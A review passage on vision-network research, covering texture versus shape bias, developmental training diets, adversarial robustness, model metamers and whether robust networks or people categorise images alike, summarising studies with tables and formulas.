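Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested which cue determines how an image is classified when shape and texture conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of shape category and texture category, or 1,280 in total, and excluded from the analysis the 80 in which both cues belonged to the same category.

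The shape-bias score is

shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network gives the shape category for 180 of the other 1,200 images, the texture category for 620, and neither for 400. Its shape bias is 180/(180 + 620) = 22.5%, because answers that match neither don't count. A second network might give 90 shape answers, 10 texture answers and 1,100 that match neither. Its shape bias is 90%, although it recognised the shape in only 7.5% of the images. The score therefore measures the balance between shape and texture answers, not how well a network recognises shapes.

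Ten people had an average shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for a standard ResNet-50 and 17.2% to 42.9% for three other convolutional networks. The instructions these people received favoured neither shape nor texture. When Geirhos and colleagues told another group to ignore shape and choose the texture category, the group still gave many shape answers.

A network may have little need to learn shapes if texture is enough for its task. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from patches 9 pixels wide, so it cannot use the way an object's parts fit together. Its top five predictions included the correct ImageNet label for 70.0% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

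### Training on restyled images

To make texture uninformative, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. They then tested it and three other versions on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, where a lower corruption error is better:

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Corruption error |
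|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.13% | 76.7 |
| Restyled photographs | 60.18% | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.59% | 69.3 |
| Both, then photographs again | 76.72% | 73.8 |

The network trained only on restyled images did no better on ImageNet-C than the ordinary one, despite its much higher shape bias. It did better with noise but worse with blur, changes in brightness and JPEG compression. Its lower accuracy on undamaged photographs partly explains the lack of overall improvement, and in a separate set of distortion tests it beat the ordinary network on nearly every distortion except blur. Training on both restyled and ordinary images clearly improved robustness to corruption, but the much greater variety of images could have helped whether or not the network came to rely on shape.

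### Does shape bias cause the improvement?

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two explanations by training networks on edge maps, which are black-and-white drawings of an image's contours. Edge maps keep the shape and remove the texture without adding any variety of style. Using 20 ImageNet classes, they trained each ResNet-18 on one kind of modified image first, then mixed in ordinary photographs, so that all the networks reached about 87% accuracy on undamaged photographs. The shape and texture answers below are for 100 cue-conflict images, and the shape bias is calculated from those answers.

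| First trained on | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.69% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.01% |
| Restyled edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.81% |
| Edge maps, with restyled photographs added later | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.55% |
| Restyled photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.64% |
| Photographs blended with restyled edge maps | 22 | 13 | 63% | 78.96% |

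Training on edge maps raised shape bias from 22% to 75% without improving robustness to corruption. The most robust network had a shape bias of only 63%, and all four networks trained on restyled images were more robust than the two that were not. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles improves robustness and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. Taking styles from other photographs instead of paintings worked nearly as well.

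Part of their argument depends on how they measured shape bias. They call the edge-map network more shape-biased than the one trained on restyled photographs because it gave more shape answers (46 against 34). But it also gave more texture answers, so by the usual score it was less shape-biased. The comparison between edge maps and ordinary photographs doesn't have this problem, and it is enough to show that raising shape bias does not reliably improve corruption robustness.

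Shape bias could still relate differently to adversarial robustness. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training, testing them against PGD attacks and on corrupted images, sketches and other renditions. Across all 48, networks with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs. Among the adversarially trained networks, robustness to attack rose with shape bias up to about 50% and then fell, so the most robust networks had a much lower shape bias than humans, whose figure is 96%.

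Adversarial training probably explains much of the link between shape bias and resistance to attack, because it tends to raise both. All the networks that performed best under attack had been adversarially trained. Gavrikov and Keuper say that their results neither prove nor rule out a causal link, partly because their adversarially trained networks were so alike. It is also unclear whether shape bias made the brain-guided networks of Shao and colleagues more robust, since the two rose together. Among networks without adversarial training, Gavrikov and Keuper found only a moderate correlation between shape bias and performance on sketches and renditions. Some correlation is plausible because a sketch has the shape of an object but not its usual texture.

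### Does the test measure reliance on texture?

A network can prefer texture when two cues conflict without needing it when they agree. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also object to the way Geirhos and colleagues made and used their images:

- The "texture" often includes colour and pieces of shape. A bottle texture, for instance, comes from a photograph of many bottles.
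- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture signal covers more of the image than the shape does.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each object, which may have encouraged them to match shapes.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts. To weaken texture they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and to remove colour they turned the images grey. Twenty people and 12 networks classified images from the same 16 categories. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each kept:

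| Viewer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The ordinary ResNet-50's performance fell far more when Burgert and colleagues disrupted local shape than when they weakened texture. They conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this dependence without a new network design.

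The measurements do not show that texture is unimportant, though. In a separate check with almost the same settings, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture by the researchers' own measure. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between squares, which may confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because Geirhos and colleagues allow a texture to contain small shapes, so some of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape would count as texture in the earlier study.

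Both studies find that an ordinary ResNet-50 depends more than people do on small-scale detail, but they disagree about whether to call that detail "texture". If "texture" is the wrong name, raising a network's shape-bias score may not make it any better at using overall shape. The best cue also depends on the task. Networks trained on satellite images relied much more on texture, which is useful for recognising fields and residential areas.

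### Images from birth to age 25

Infants learn to see with immature vision, while networks usually train on sharp, colourful photographs from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) built a training schedule, called a developmental visual diet (DVD), that imitates how human vision improves from birth to age 25. They fitted curves to decades of measurements of acuity (sharpness), contrast sensitivity and colour vision, and used them to alter each training image according to the network's simulated age.

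For acuity, they blur the image. The width of the blur in pixels is

σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100 · x)

where w is the width of the image and x is the acuity as a fraction. Someone with 20/600 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what a person with normal vision sees from 600 feet. For an image 224 pixels wide, this level of acuity gives a blur of about 9 pixels. Normal 20/20 vision gives 0.3 pixels, which is hardly visible.

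For contrast, they split the image into waves of different spatial frequencies and delete the weak ones. The threshold at an age of t months is

T = P · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

Here P is the power of the strongest wave in the image, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant β sets how severe the filter is at birth, and λ affects how quickly it weakens. If β = 0.0001 and C is close to 0, the filter deletes every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. The filter deletes nothing when C reaches 1.

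Mixing each image with a grey copy reduces its colour. If colour sensitivity is 30% of the adult level, the mix is 30% colour image and 70% grey copy. The altered images are used only in training, and all the tests use full-resolution images.

Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. They report three variants of the diet, which simulate one, two or four months of development per pass through the data, so reaching age 25 takes 300, 150 or 75 passes.

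- DVD-S, the slowest, raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.90, which is within the human range.
- DVD-B had a shape bias of 0.83, but its accuracy on ordinary images was 4.3 percentage points lower than without the diet.
- DVD-P, the fastest, had a shape bias of 0.70 and was slightly more accurate, at 65.03% compared with 62.99%.

The researchers chose these variants by comparing the accuracy and shape bias of 48 combinations of settings on a smaller dataset, so it is not surprising that DVD-S does well on the shape-bias test. But shape bias also rose when they used the same settings on ecoset and ImageNet, and the DVD-B settings raised it in eight other network designs.

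### Which part of the diet matters?

Earlier work on infant-like training concentrated on blur. Lu and colleagues trained networks with every combination of changes in acuity, colour and contrast, and found that contrast mattered most. Contrast development alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for acuity alone, 0.44 for acuity and colour together, and 0.85 for all three. They argue that strong low-frequency waves carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones add little except texture. Blurring keeps both, but the contrast filter removes the weak ones.

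They also tested whether the order of development matters by training a network on the same levels of acuity, contrast and colour in random order. After the first 20 simulated months, the network trained in the natural order had a consistently higher shape bias. This is good evidence that the schedule increases shape bias beyond what ordinary data augmentation does. The comparison did not include corruptions or attacks, so the benefits there might not depend on the order.

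IllusionBench is a harder test of shape recognition, with 6,874 scenes in which the scenery forms the outline of an object. DVD-S, this time trained on ImageNet, identified the hidden shape in 36.21% of the images, compared with 8.71% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained on restyled images identified 14.32%, although such networks score highly on the cue-conflict test. A high shape-bias score is therefore weak evidence that a network can put together an overall shape.

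Lu and colleagues also report that DVD-S beat three large multimodal models: Gemini 2.0 Flash (21.24%), GPT-4o (15.17%) and Llama 4 Scout (12.47%). Newer models have since replaced these. The comparison was also rather unfair. The published prompt told the models to choose one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes but did not mention a hidden shape, so a model that named something in the scenery had arguably followed it.

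### Corruptions and attacks

The diet made the network much more robust to corrupted images. Lu and colleagues tested DVD-B on 16 kinds of corruption. When the corruption was severe, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on images with noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on images with quality problems such as JPEG compression. As blur increased, its accuracy fell at about the same rate as people's. The diet includes blurred images, which makes the blur result less impressive than the others, but it doesn't include rain or added noise.

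The evidence on attacks is much weaker. Accuracy rose from 11% to 39% under PGD, and from 17% to 40% under the single-step fast gradient sign attack. But these attacks changed pixel values by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a sixteenth of the RobustBench limit for ImageNet. The researchers also count random noise as a "black-box attack", although it actually tests corruption robustness.

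Lu and colleagues compared DVD-B with networks they had trained adversarially at limits of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255:

| | Adversarial training | DVD-B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based attacks | resists them well | better than ordinary training, tested only at tiny limits |
| Impulse noise at the highest severity | about half as accurate as DVD-B | about twice as accurate as adversarial training |
| Other image damage | better on JPEG compression | similar or better on most other kinds |
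| Training time | 4.62 times as long as DVD-B | shorter |
| Shape bias | below the human range | close to the human range |

They call the diet a competitive alternative to adversarial training. That is fair for image damage, where the diet takes less compute and is usually at least as good. But these results give no evidence that it could replace adversarial training against an attacker who can search for the worst perturbation.

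The results also do not show that shape bias caused the gains. Contrast development contributed most to both shape bias and robustness, so the same change to the images may have produced each separately. Deleting weak waves prevents a network from learning faint patterns early in training. Small perturbations and some kinds of noise add faint patterns to an image, so a network that relies less on such patterns could be more robust even if it does not rely more on shape.

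### Shape bias without training for it

Some networks have a human-like shape bias although nobody trained them for it, or even trained them to classify. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, took models that generate images from text and used them as classifiers. For a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into pictures, the method adds noise to the test image and asks the model to restore it once for each possible class, with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". The chosen class is the k that minimises

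E[ w · ‖ x − x̂ₖ ‖² ]

where x is the test image, x̂ₖ is the version restored with the prompt for class k, and w is a weight that depends on the amount of noise. The average is over many noise patterns and noise levels. If the image shows a dog, the "dog" prompt should give the closest restoration.

Jaini and colleagues tested two diffusion models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, and a third generator, Parti, which builds images piece by piece. They compared them with ordinary classifiers on 17 sets of unusual images, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs:

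| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy on unusual images |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% |
| Parti | 92% | 58% |
| ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer | 87% | 80% |
| CLIP with one prompt per class | 80% | 55% |
| CLIP with 80 prompts per class | 57% | 71% |
| ViT-L, a smaller vision transformer | 42% | 73% |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% |
| ResNet-50 trained with diffusion-style noise | 57% | 57% |
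| The same ResNet-50, with noise also added at test | 78% | 43% |

Imagen's mistakes also resembled people's more closely than those of any other model tested, although people still agreed with one another much more than with Imagen. But the generators' shape bias does not explain their accuracy. ViT-L did slightly better than Imagen with less than half its shape bias, and CLIP became more accurate when extra prompts lowered its shape bias.

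The ResNet-50 results are the most direct evidence, because the network design stayed the same. Training with noise raised shape bias from 21% to 57% but accuracy by only one point. Adding noise at test time raised shape bias again but made the network much less accurate. Jaini and colleagues suggest that removing noise leads diffusion models to focus on low frequencies, and therefore on overall shape. Imagen also received images only 64 pixels wide, which contain little fine texture. It did poorly on images with the low frequencies removed, and all three generators were considerably worse than people at recognising rotated objects.

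Generative classifiers may have a different advantage, which is robustness to distribution shift rather than to attack. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compares them with ordinary classifiers on five datasets in which the test images differ from the training images, or in which some groups of images are harder than others. The generative classifiers did better on the shifted images or the hardest group in all five. On some of the datasets, they did better even than ordinary classifiers with the same accuracy on familiar images, so the gain there did not come only from being better classifiers overall.

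## Do robust networks see as people do?

The experiments described so far gave networks something human-like and then measured their robustness. Researchers can also look for human-like features in networks that adversarial training has already made robust. If the necessity claim is right that no network can be robust without such features, these networks should have them. Robust networks agree with people to some extent by definition, so tests on images well outside the threat model are more informative.

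### Recognisable features

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, studied the activity R(x) that an image x produces in a network's last layer before the output. They took two unrelated photographs, a source x₁ and a target x₂, and searched for the change δ to the source that minimises

‖ R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂) ‖₂

The changed picture then produces nearly the same activity as the target. With an ordinary ResNet-50, it often still looked like the source, but with an adversarially trained one it came to resemble the target, though not exactly. The search also worked when it started from random noise, and when the target showed a kind of object missing from the training data.

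Engstrom and colleagues then limited how far the search could move from the source. A small change was enough to bring the ordinary network's activity close to the target's, but for the robust network the change had to be much larger than any it had learned to resist. Training against tiny perturbations had therefore affected how the network represented images far outside the threat model.

They also visualised individual features by adjusting an image to make one unit as active as possible. This often produces patterns that mean nothing to people when done with ordinary networks, but the robust network's features were easy to recognise, like the horses and deer that Salvatore and colleagues obtained from robust networks.

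This is good evidence that robust networks learn some features that people can see. But the researchers judged the pictures by eye, without running an experiment with other viewers. People also don't necessarily rely on every feature they can see. For example, they can see the pattern of an animal's fur but mostly recognise the animal by its shape.

### A closer match to V1

Robust networks also resemble the early visual system more closely. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two networks with recordings from 166 neurons in macaque V1. They started from a theory that Stringer and colleagues had developed while studying mice. Suppose we rank the directions in which a population's responses to natural images vary, from the most variable to the least.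 The variance in the nth direction falls roughly as

n^(−α)

The hundredth direction has a hundredth of the variance of the first if α = 1, and a tenth if α = 0.5. A low α therefore means much of the activity depends on fine details of the image. According to the theory, when α is below 1, a tiny change in the image can produce an arbitrarily large change in the response.

In macaque V1, α was close to 1, as in mice. The robust networks had higher values than the ordinary ones, as the theory suggests, but still far below 1.

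Kong and colleagues also showed the networks striped patches to find out which spatial frequency each unit preferred. They scored how closely the mix of preferences matched that of V1 neurons. Adversarial training raised the score from 0.763 to 0.817 for ResNet-50 and from 0.771 to 0.790 for ResNet-18. The second gain is smaller than the standard deviation of repeated measurements, which was nearly 0.04. All the networks still had many units that preferred the finest stripes, which few V1 neurons do. The robust networks also predicted the responses of V1 neurons better.

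These results concern V1, an early stage of vision where neurons respond to simple local patterns such as edges. Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on faint, fine detail. This could make its early layers more like V1 without making it recognise objects as people do.

### Model metamers

Two different mixtures of light can look exactly the same to a person. Such pairs, which vision scientists call metamers, show which differences the visual system discards. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to networks. A model metamer is an artificial image that produces almost the same activity as a natural image at some stage of a network.

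To make one, they recorded the activity A that a photograph produced at the chosen stage. They then started with an image of random noise, which produced activity A′, and adjusted its pixels step by step to minimise

‖ A − A′ ‖ / ‖ A ‖

The network's weights stayed fixed. Later stages receive their input from the matched stage, so their activity also matches and the network gives the metamer the same label as the photograph. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the label was the same and the activity matched far more closely than it would for two random images.

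They then asked people which of 16 categories each metamer belonged to. If the network discards only information that people don't need to recognise objects, people should still be able to name the object, even if the metamer doesn't look identical to the photograph.

People easily recognised metamers from early stages, because those stages discard little information. Recognition worsened from stage to stage, and at the last stages people did little better than guessing. Many of the late metamers looked like noise. All ten networks in the main experiments showed this pattern, including CLIP and others trained on very large datasets. So did networks that learned without labels. Training on restyled images, which raises shape bias, did not make the metamers easier to recognise.

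Adversarial training made metamers significantly more recognisable to people in all five of the adversarially trained vision networks, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. But people still failed to recognise many of the late-stage metamers. Even the successes may be overstated, because a person can pick the right category out of 16 from a badly distorted image.

More robust networks did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 26 networks, robustness and metamer recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but most of this came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

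Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an older convolutional network. One blurs its signals slightly before each step that reduces their resolution, and the other has the fixed V1-like front end of VOneNet. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised the blurring network's metamers much more often. Hoak and colleagues suspect that earlier tests overestimated VOneNet's robustness, which makes this comparison less secure.

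Neither robustness nor having recognisable metamers implies the other. A network is robust if it correctly labels images that people cannot tell apart from the original. It passes the metamer test if people correctly label images that the network represents in the same way as the original. A code that copied every pixel would pass the metamer test because it discards nothing, but a classifier that used this code could still be fragile.

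### Invariances of its own

A network's metamers could be unrecognisable to people either because people and machines discard different information or because each network discards different information from the others. To find out which, Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to all the others. The other networks generally failed on the same metamers as people. The correlation between human and machine recognition was at least 0.86 for both the vision networks and a set of speech-recognition networks.

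Much of what a network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these peculiarities, since other networks were also better at recognising the metamers of adversarially trained networks.

People might have peculiarities of their own, but nobody can check by making metamers for a particular person, because the method requires access to all of the activity at some stage of that person's visual system. Feather and colleagues argue that recognition does not inevitably involve such peculiarities, because changes to training and design reduced them in networks. That makes it plausible that people have fewer of them, but it is not direct evidence about people.

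### The search method changes the verdict

Many different images can produce the same activity in a network, and the search finds only some of them. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, showed how much depends on which ones it finds. They wrote the quantity that the search minimises as

‖ g(xₜ) − g(x) ‖ / ‖ g(xₜ) ‖ + λ · R(x)

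Here g is the network's activity, xₜ is the target photograph and x is the image under construction. R is an optional extra term with weight λ, and they compared three choices:

- With no extra term, the search only has to match the activity, as in the work of Feather and colleagues.
- A "human-leaning" term penalises fine, noisy detail, so the images look more natural.
- An adversarial term rewards images that look as different as possible from the target.

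Each search started from random noise. The researchers counted how many of the finished images looked closer to the target than to that noise, using LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity that is itself based on neural networks. The first three rows are for CIFAR-10 and the last two for ImageNet:

| Network | Accuracy under attack | No extra term | Human-leaning term | Adversarial term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
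| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 50.9% | 63.3% | 79.0% | 0.3% |
| VGG16, adversarial training | 48.4% | 0.3% | 41.4% | 1.0% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 0% | 0% | 21.1% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 38.8% | 51.0% | 45.8% | 14.0% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0% | 0% | 16.3% | 0% |

The human-leaning term steers the search towards natural-looking images, which makes even ordinary networks look partly human-like. The adversarial term makes nearly every network look far from human-like. The choice of search can therefore explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether the later layers of networks have human-like invariances.

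The two robust CIFAR-10 networks also differ greatly, even though VGG16 was almost as robust as ResNet-18. With no extra term, VGG16's images were almost never closer to the target by LPIPS. The rates were higher when people judged the images in a survey, but the gap between the networks was still large. People judged 38.8% of VGG16's images closer to the target, compared with 96% of ResNet-18's.

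The near-zero scores in the last column are less certain than they appear. The adversarial term makes the search increase the LPIPS distance from the target, and the researchers then used LPIPS to score the result. The search may partly have found images that LPIPS rates as more different from their targets than people would. The survey did not include these images, although the published examples look nothing like their targets.

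Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing networks without an extra term, because the adversarial term gives almost all of them similar, very low scores. That is sensible for ranking networks. But the worst case matters most when testing whether a network ignores *only* what people ignore, because a single clear counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't.

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, chose an output unit in a ResNet-50, such as the one for "cup", and looked for images that changed the activity at an earlier stage as much as possible while keeping the unit's activity nearly the same. They used an image generator to produce the candidates, which made them less likely to be pure noise. Maximizing the change in the pixels mainly altered brightness and contrast. Maximizing the change in a middle layer's activity mainly altered texture, and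 in a deep layer's, pose.

When the search worked on pixels, people and other networks recognised the robust network's images better than the ordinary network's. This advantage shrank as the search moved to deeper layers, because the robust network's images became harder to recognise and the ordinary network's became easier. Tausani and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does not make a network's high-level invariances easier for people to interpret.

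### Decisions in the monkey brain

If adversarial training helps mainly at low levels, robust networks might match V1 better without matching the later areas that support object recognition. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) examined these later areas in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, using Majaj and colleagues' recordings from V4 and IT. The recordings contain the responses of 100 neurons in each of two macaques to 3,200 images of objects in eight categories.

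For each pair of categories, such as cars and chairs, the researchers found the direction in the space of the monkeys' neural activity that best separated the two. An image's position along this direction is its decision variable, which measures how strongly the activity favours one category over the other. They did the same for the last layer before each network's output. They then correlated the decision variables of two observers (monkeys or networks) across images of the same category, and averaged the results over all the categories and pairs.

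The measure captures more than accuracy. Suppose two observers both classify 90% of the cars correctly. Their decision variables will be highly correlated if the same cars look slightly chair-like to both, but the correlation will be low if each is unsure about different cars.

Noise in the recordings would make the observers look less similar than they are. To correct for this, Qian and colleagues split each observer's neurons or units into two halves and measured how well the halves agreed. If two observers have a raw correlation of 0.4 and each one's halves have a correlation of 0.8, the corrected value is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. These are the corrected averages:

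| Comparison | Decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 ordinary ImageNet networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets with the monkeys | 0.24 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training did not make the networks' decisions more like the monkeys'. It made networks with different designs more like one another, which fits the finding that it removes some of each network's peculiarities. The networks seem to converge on a shared solution that differs from the monkeys'. Among the 43 ordinary networks, the more accurate ones on ImageNet tended to match the monkeys less well.

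This result is compatible with the better match to V1 that Kong and colleagues found. They studied an earlier area and let a regression freely reweight a network's features to predict each neuron. Decision variable correlation depends only on the direction that best separates two categories, so a network can contain the information needed to predict neurons and still score poorly on this measure.

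The benchmark of 0.57 comes from a single comparison, because the study used only two monkeys. Qian and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to people, because objects such as cars and chairs may matter less to monkeys.

### Images that make robust networks disagree

If all robust networks had to classify objects as people do, they would agree with one another wherever people agree. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* using controversial stimuli, which are images designed to make two networks disagree.

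Golan and colleagues introduced the method in 2020 with MNIST digits and small CIFAR-10 images. When they made images that an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one classified differently, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained network. When they made images that two robust networks classified differently, people often could not recognise anything in them. To avoid this problem, Reznik and colleagues used BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, and searched for generator inputs that would produce controversial images. All the resulting images contained object-like forms.

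Suppose the researchers want network 1 to see category A and network 2 to see category B. The search minimises

−log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the networks give to those categories. If both probabilities are 0.99, the total is about 0.02. If one falls to 0.01, the total rises to about 4.6. A low total therefore requires both networks to be confident and to disagree. The search did not use gradients, so a network could not evade it by having uninformative ones.

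The four networks, ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, were all adversarially trained on ImageNet. Their accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255 ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. For each of the six pairs of networks, the researchers made three images for every ordered pair of eight categories, which included lion, golden retriever, race car and garbage truck. This gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images.

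The analysis included 60 people, who each judged 168 images, and ten people judged each image. They chose between the two networks' categories and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The noise ceiling in the table is how often a person's answer matched the majority answer of the other nine people who judged the same image.

| Networks and judgements | Agreement with people | Noise ceiling |
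|---|---|---|
| Four networks, each on images that targeted it | 48.6–51.3% | 85.0–86.8% |
| The same, only judgements that people called certain | 48.0–52.6% | 92.6–93.5% |
| 17 other robust networks, on all the images | 60.7–73.2% | 85.9% |

The people mostly agreed with one another, so the images were not simply ambiguous. Even on images that all ten people put in the same category, the targeted networks agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When Reznik and colleagues took confidence into account, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L did slightly better than chance but still far worse than people.

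Each image targeted two networks that favoured opposite categories, so each human answer matched exactly one of them. The average across the four networks therefore had to be about 50%, however human-like they were, and only the division of matches between them could vary. In a simulation, Reznik and colleagues showed that a network with the same preferences as the average person would have scored 85.5% to 87.9% on images that targeted it, while its opponents would have scored lower. None of the four networks scored close to that, so each had confident errors that the search could find.

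The networks agreed with people more often on images that targeted other pairs, 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. So part of the mismatch was specific to the targeted network. Feather and colleagues similarly found that many invariances were specific to a single network.

The 17 additional networks are better evidence of a general gap between robust networks and people, because the researchers did not use them to make or choose the images. On average, these networks agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time.

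Even this comparison is not completely fair. Researchers cannot run the same search on a person, so nobody knows whether each person also has confident errors that a targeted image would expose. The 17 networks were not targeted, but they also learned from ImageNet and may share some errors with the four that were. The 14-percentage-point gap therefore applies to images chosen to make robust networks disagree, and it is probably smaller for ordinary photographs.

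The study also included no ordinary networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training brought these networks closer to people. Golan and colleagues' earlier results suggest that adversarial training can do so. Robust networks may match human perception better than ordinary networks do, but still much less closely than another person would.

### Why robust networks can disagree with people

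Reznik and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that adversarial training constrains a network's answers only near natural images. It does not specify where category boundaries should lie in the rest of image space.

Two networks can be equally robust and still rely on different features. Suppose each image has two features, shape s and fur pattern t. Every cat in the training set has (s, t) = (1, 1), every dog has (−1, −1), and an attacker can change each feature by at most 0.5. One network labels an image "cat" whenever s is positive, and another whenever t is positive. Both classify every training image correctly, even under attack, because the attacker cannot change the sign of either feature. But if an animal has a cat's shape and a dog's fur, at (1, −1), the first network labels it "cat" and the second "dog". Most people would go by shape and agree with the first. Adversarial training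 within this limit gives no reason to prefer either network.

The example also shows how a network can have recognisable features without human-like category boundaries. An image that strongly activated the second network's only feature would show dog or cat fur, which people would recognise at once. This is consistent with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that adversarial training changes a network's behaviour far from the training images, because those changes need not bring its category boundaries into line with human ones.

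A defender of the necessity claim could reply that none of these networks is fully robust. Swin-L, the most robust of the four targeted networks, still fails on more than a third of images under attack, and human-like boundaries might appear only as robustness approaches 100%. If so, we might expect agreement with people to rise as networks become more robust. Reznik and colleagues found no significant such relationship among the 17 additional networks, whose accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 38.8% to 61.4%. With so few networks, they could have missed a weak trend. But the toy example shows that even perfect robustness within a fixed threat model would not guarantee agreement outside it.

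A wider threat model would leave the network less freedom, provided that it contained only changes that people ignore. Reznik and colleagues suggest generative classifiers as another approach, because training them may also guide their answers on images that adversarial training leaves unconstrained. In Golan and colleagues' tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, generative classifiers predicted people's answers better than ordinary ones did, but researchers have not yet established whether this advantage holds for category boundaries on ImageNet.

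## How robust is human perception itself?

Researchers have not measured how well people resist adversarial attacks the way they measure it for networks. An attacker with a network's weights can compute a damaging change to an image, but nobody can read the connections in a person's visual system. Researchers therefore show people images perturbed to fool networks, which tests only whether an attack on a network also works on people. The effects range from slightly biased choices to seeing a different animal, depending mainly on the size of the perturbation and the kind of network used to make it.

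### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can predict how a network misclassifies an image. In their first experiment, 200 people looked at 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet had classified as familiar objects, such as a golden blob it labelled "bagel". For each pattern, they saw AlexNet's label and a random alternative, and guessed which was AlexNet's. They were right 74% of the time.

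Zhou and Firestone ran seven more experiments, mostly reporting how many people did better than chance. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% of people did. But Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that matching AlexNet on just two of the 48 patterns was enough to count. They calculated the average agreement instead:

| Images and choice | Agreement with the network | Guessing |
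|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | about 10% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static, eight images | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine labels | 16% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, two labels | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with an adversarial texture, two labels | 59.6% | 50% |

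People may have beaten chance by matching colours and simple shapes. Dujmović and colleagues tested this on ten of the patterns by offering alternatives that shared such features. For an orange curve that the network labelled a volcano, the other options were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random.

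People can therefore pick up some of the cues that networks use, but this doesn't mean the images fool them. Zhou and Firestone similarly point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. They also doubt that anyone would see a gibbon in the perturbed panda.

### A small bias

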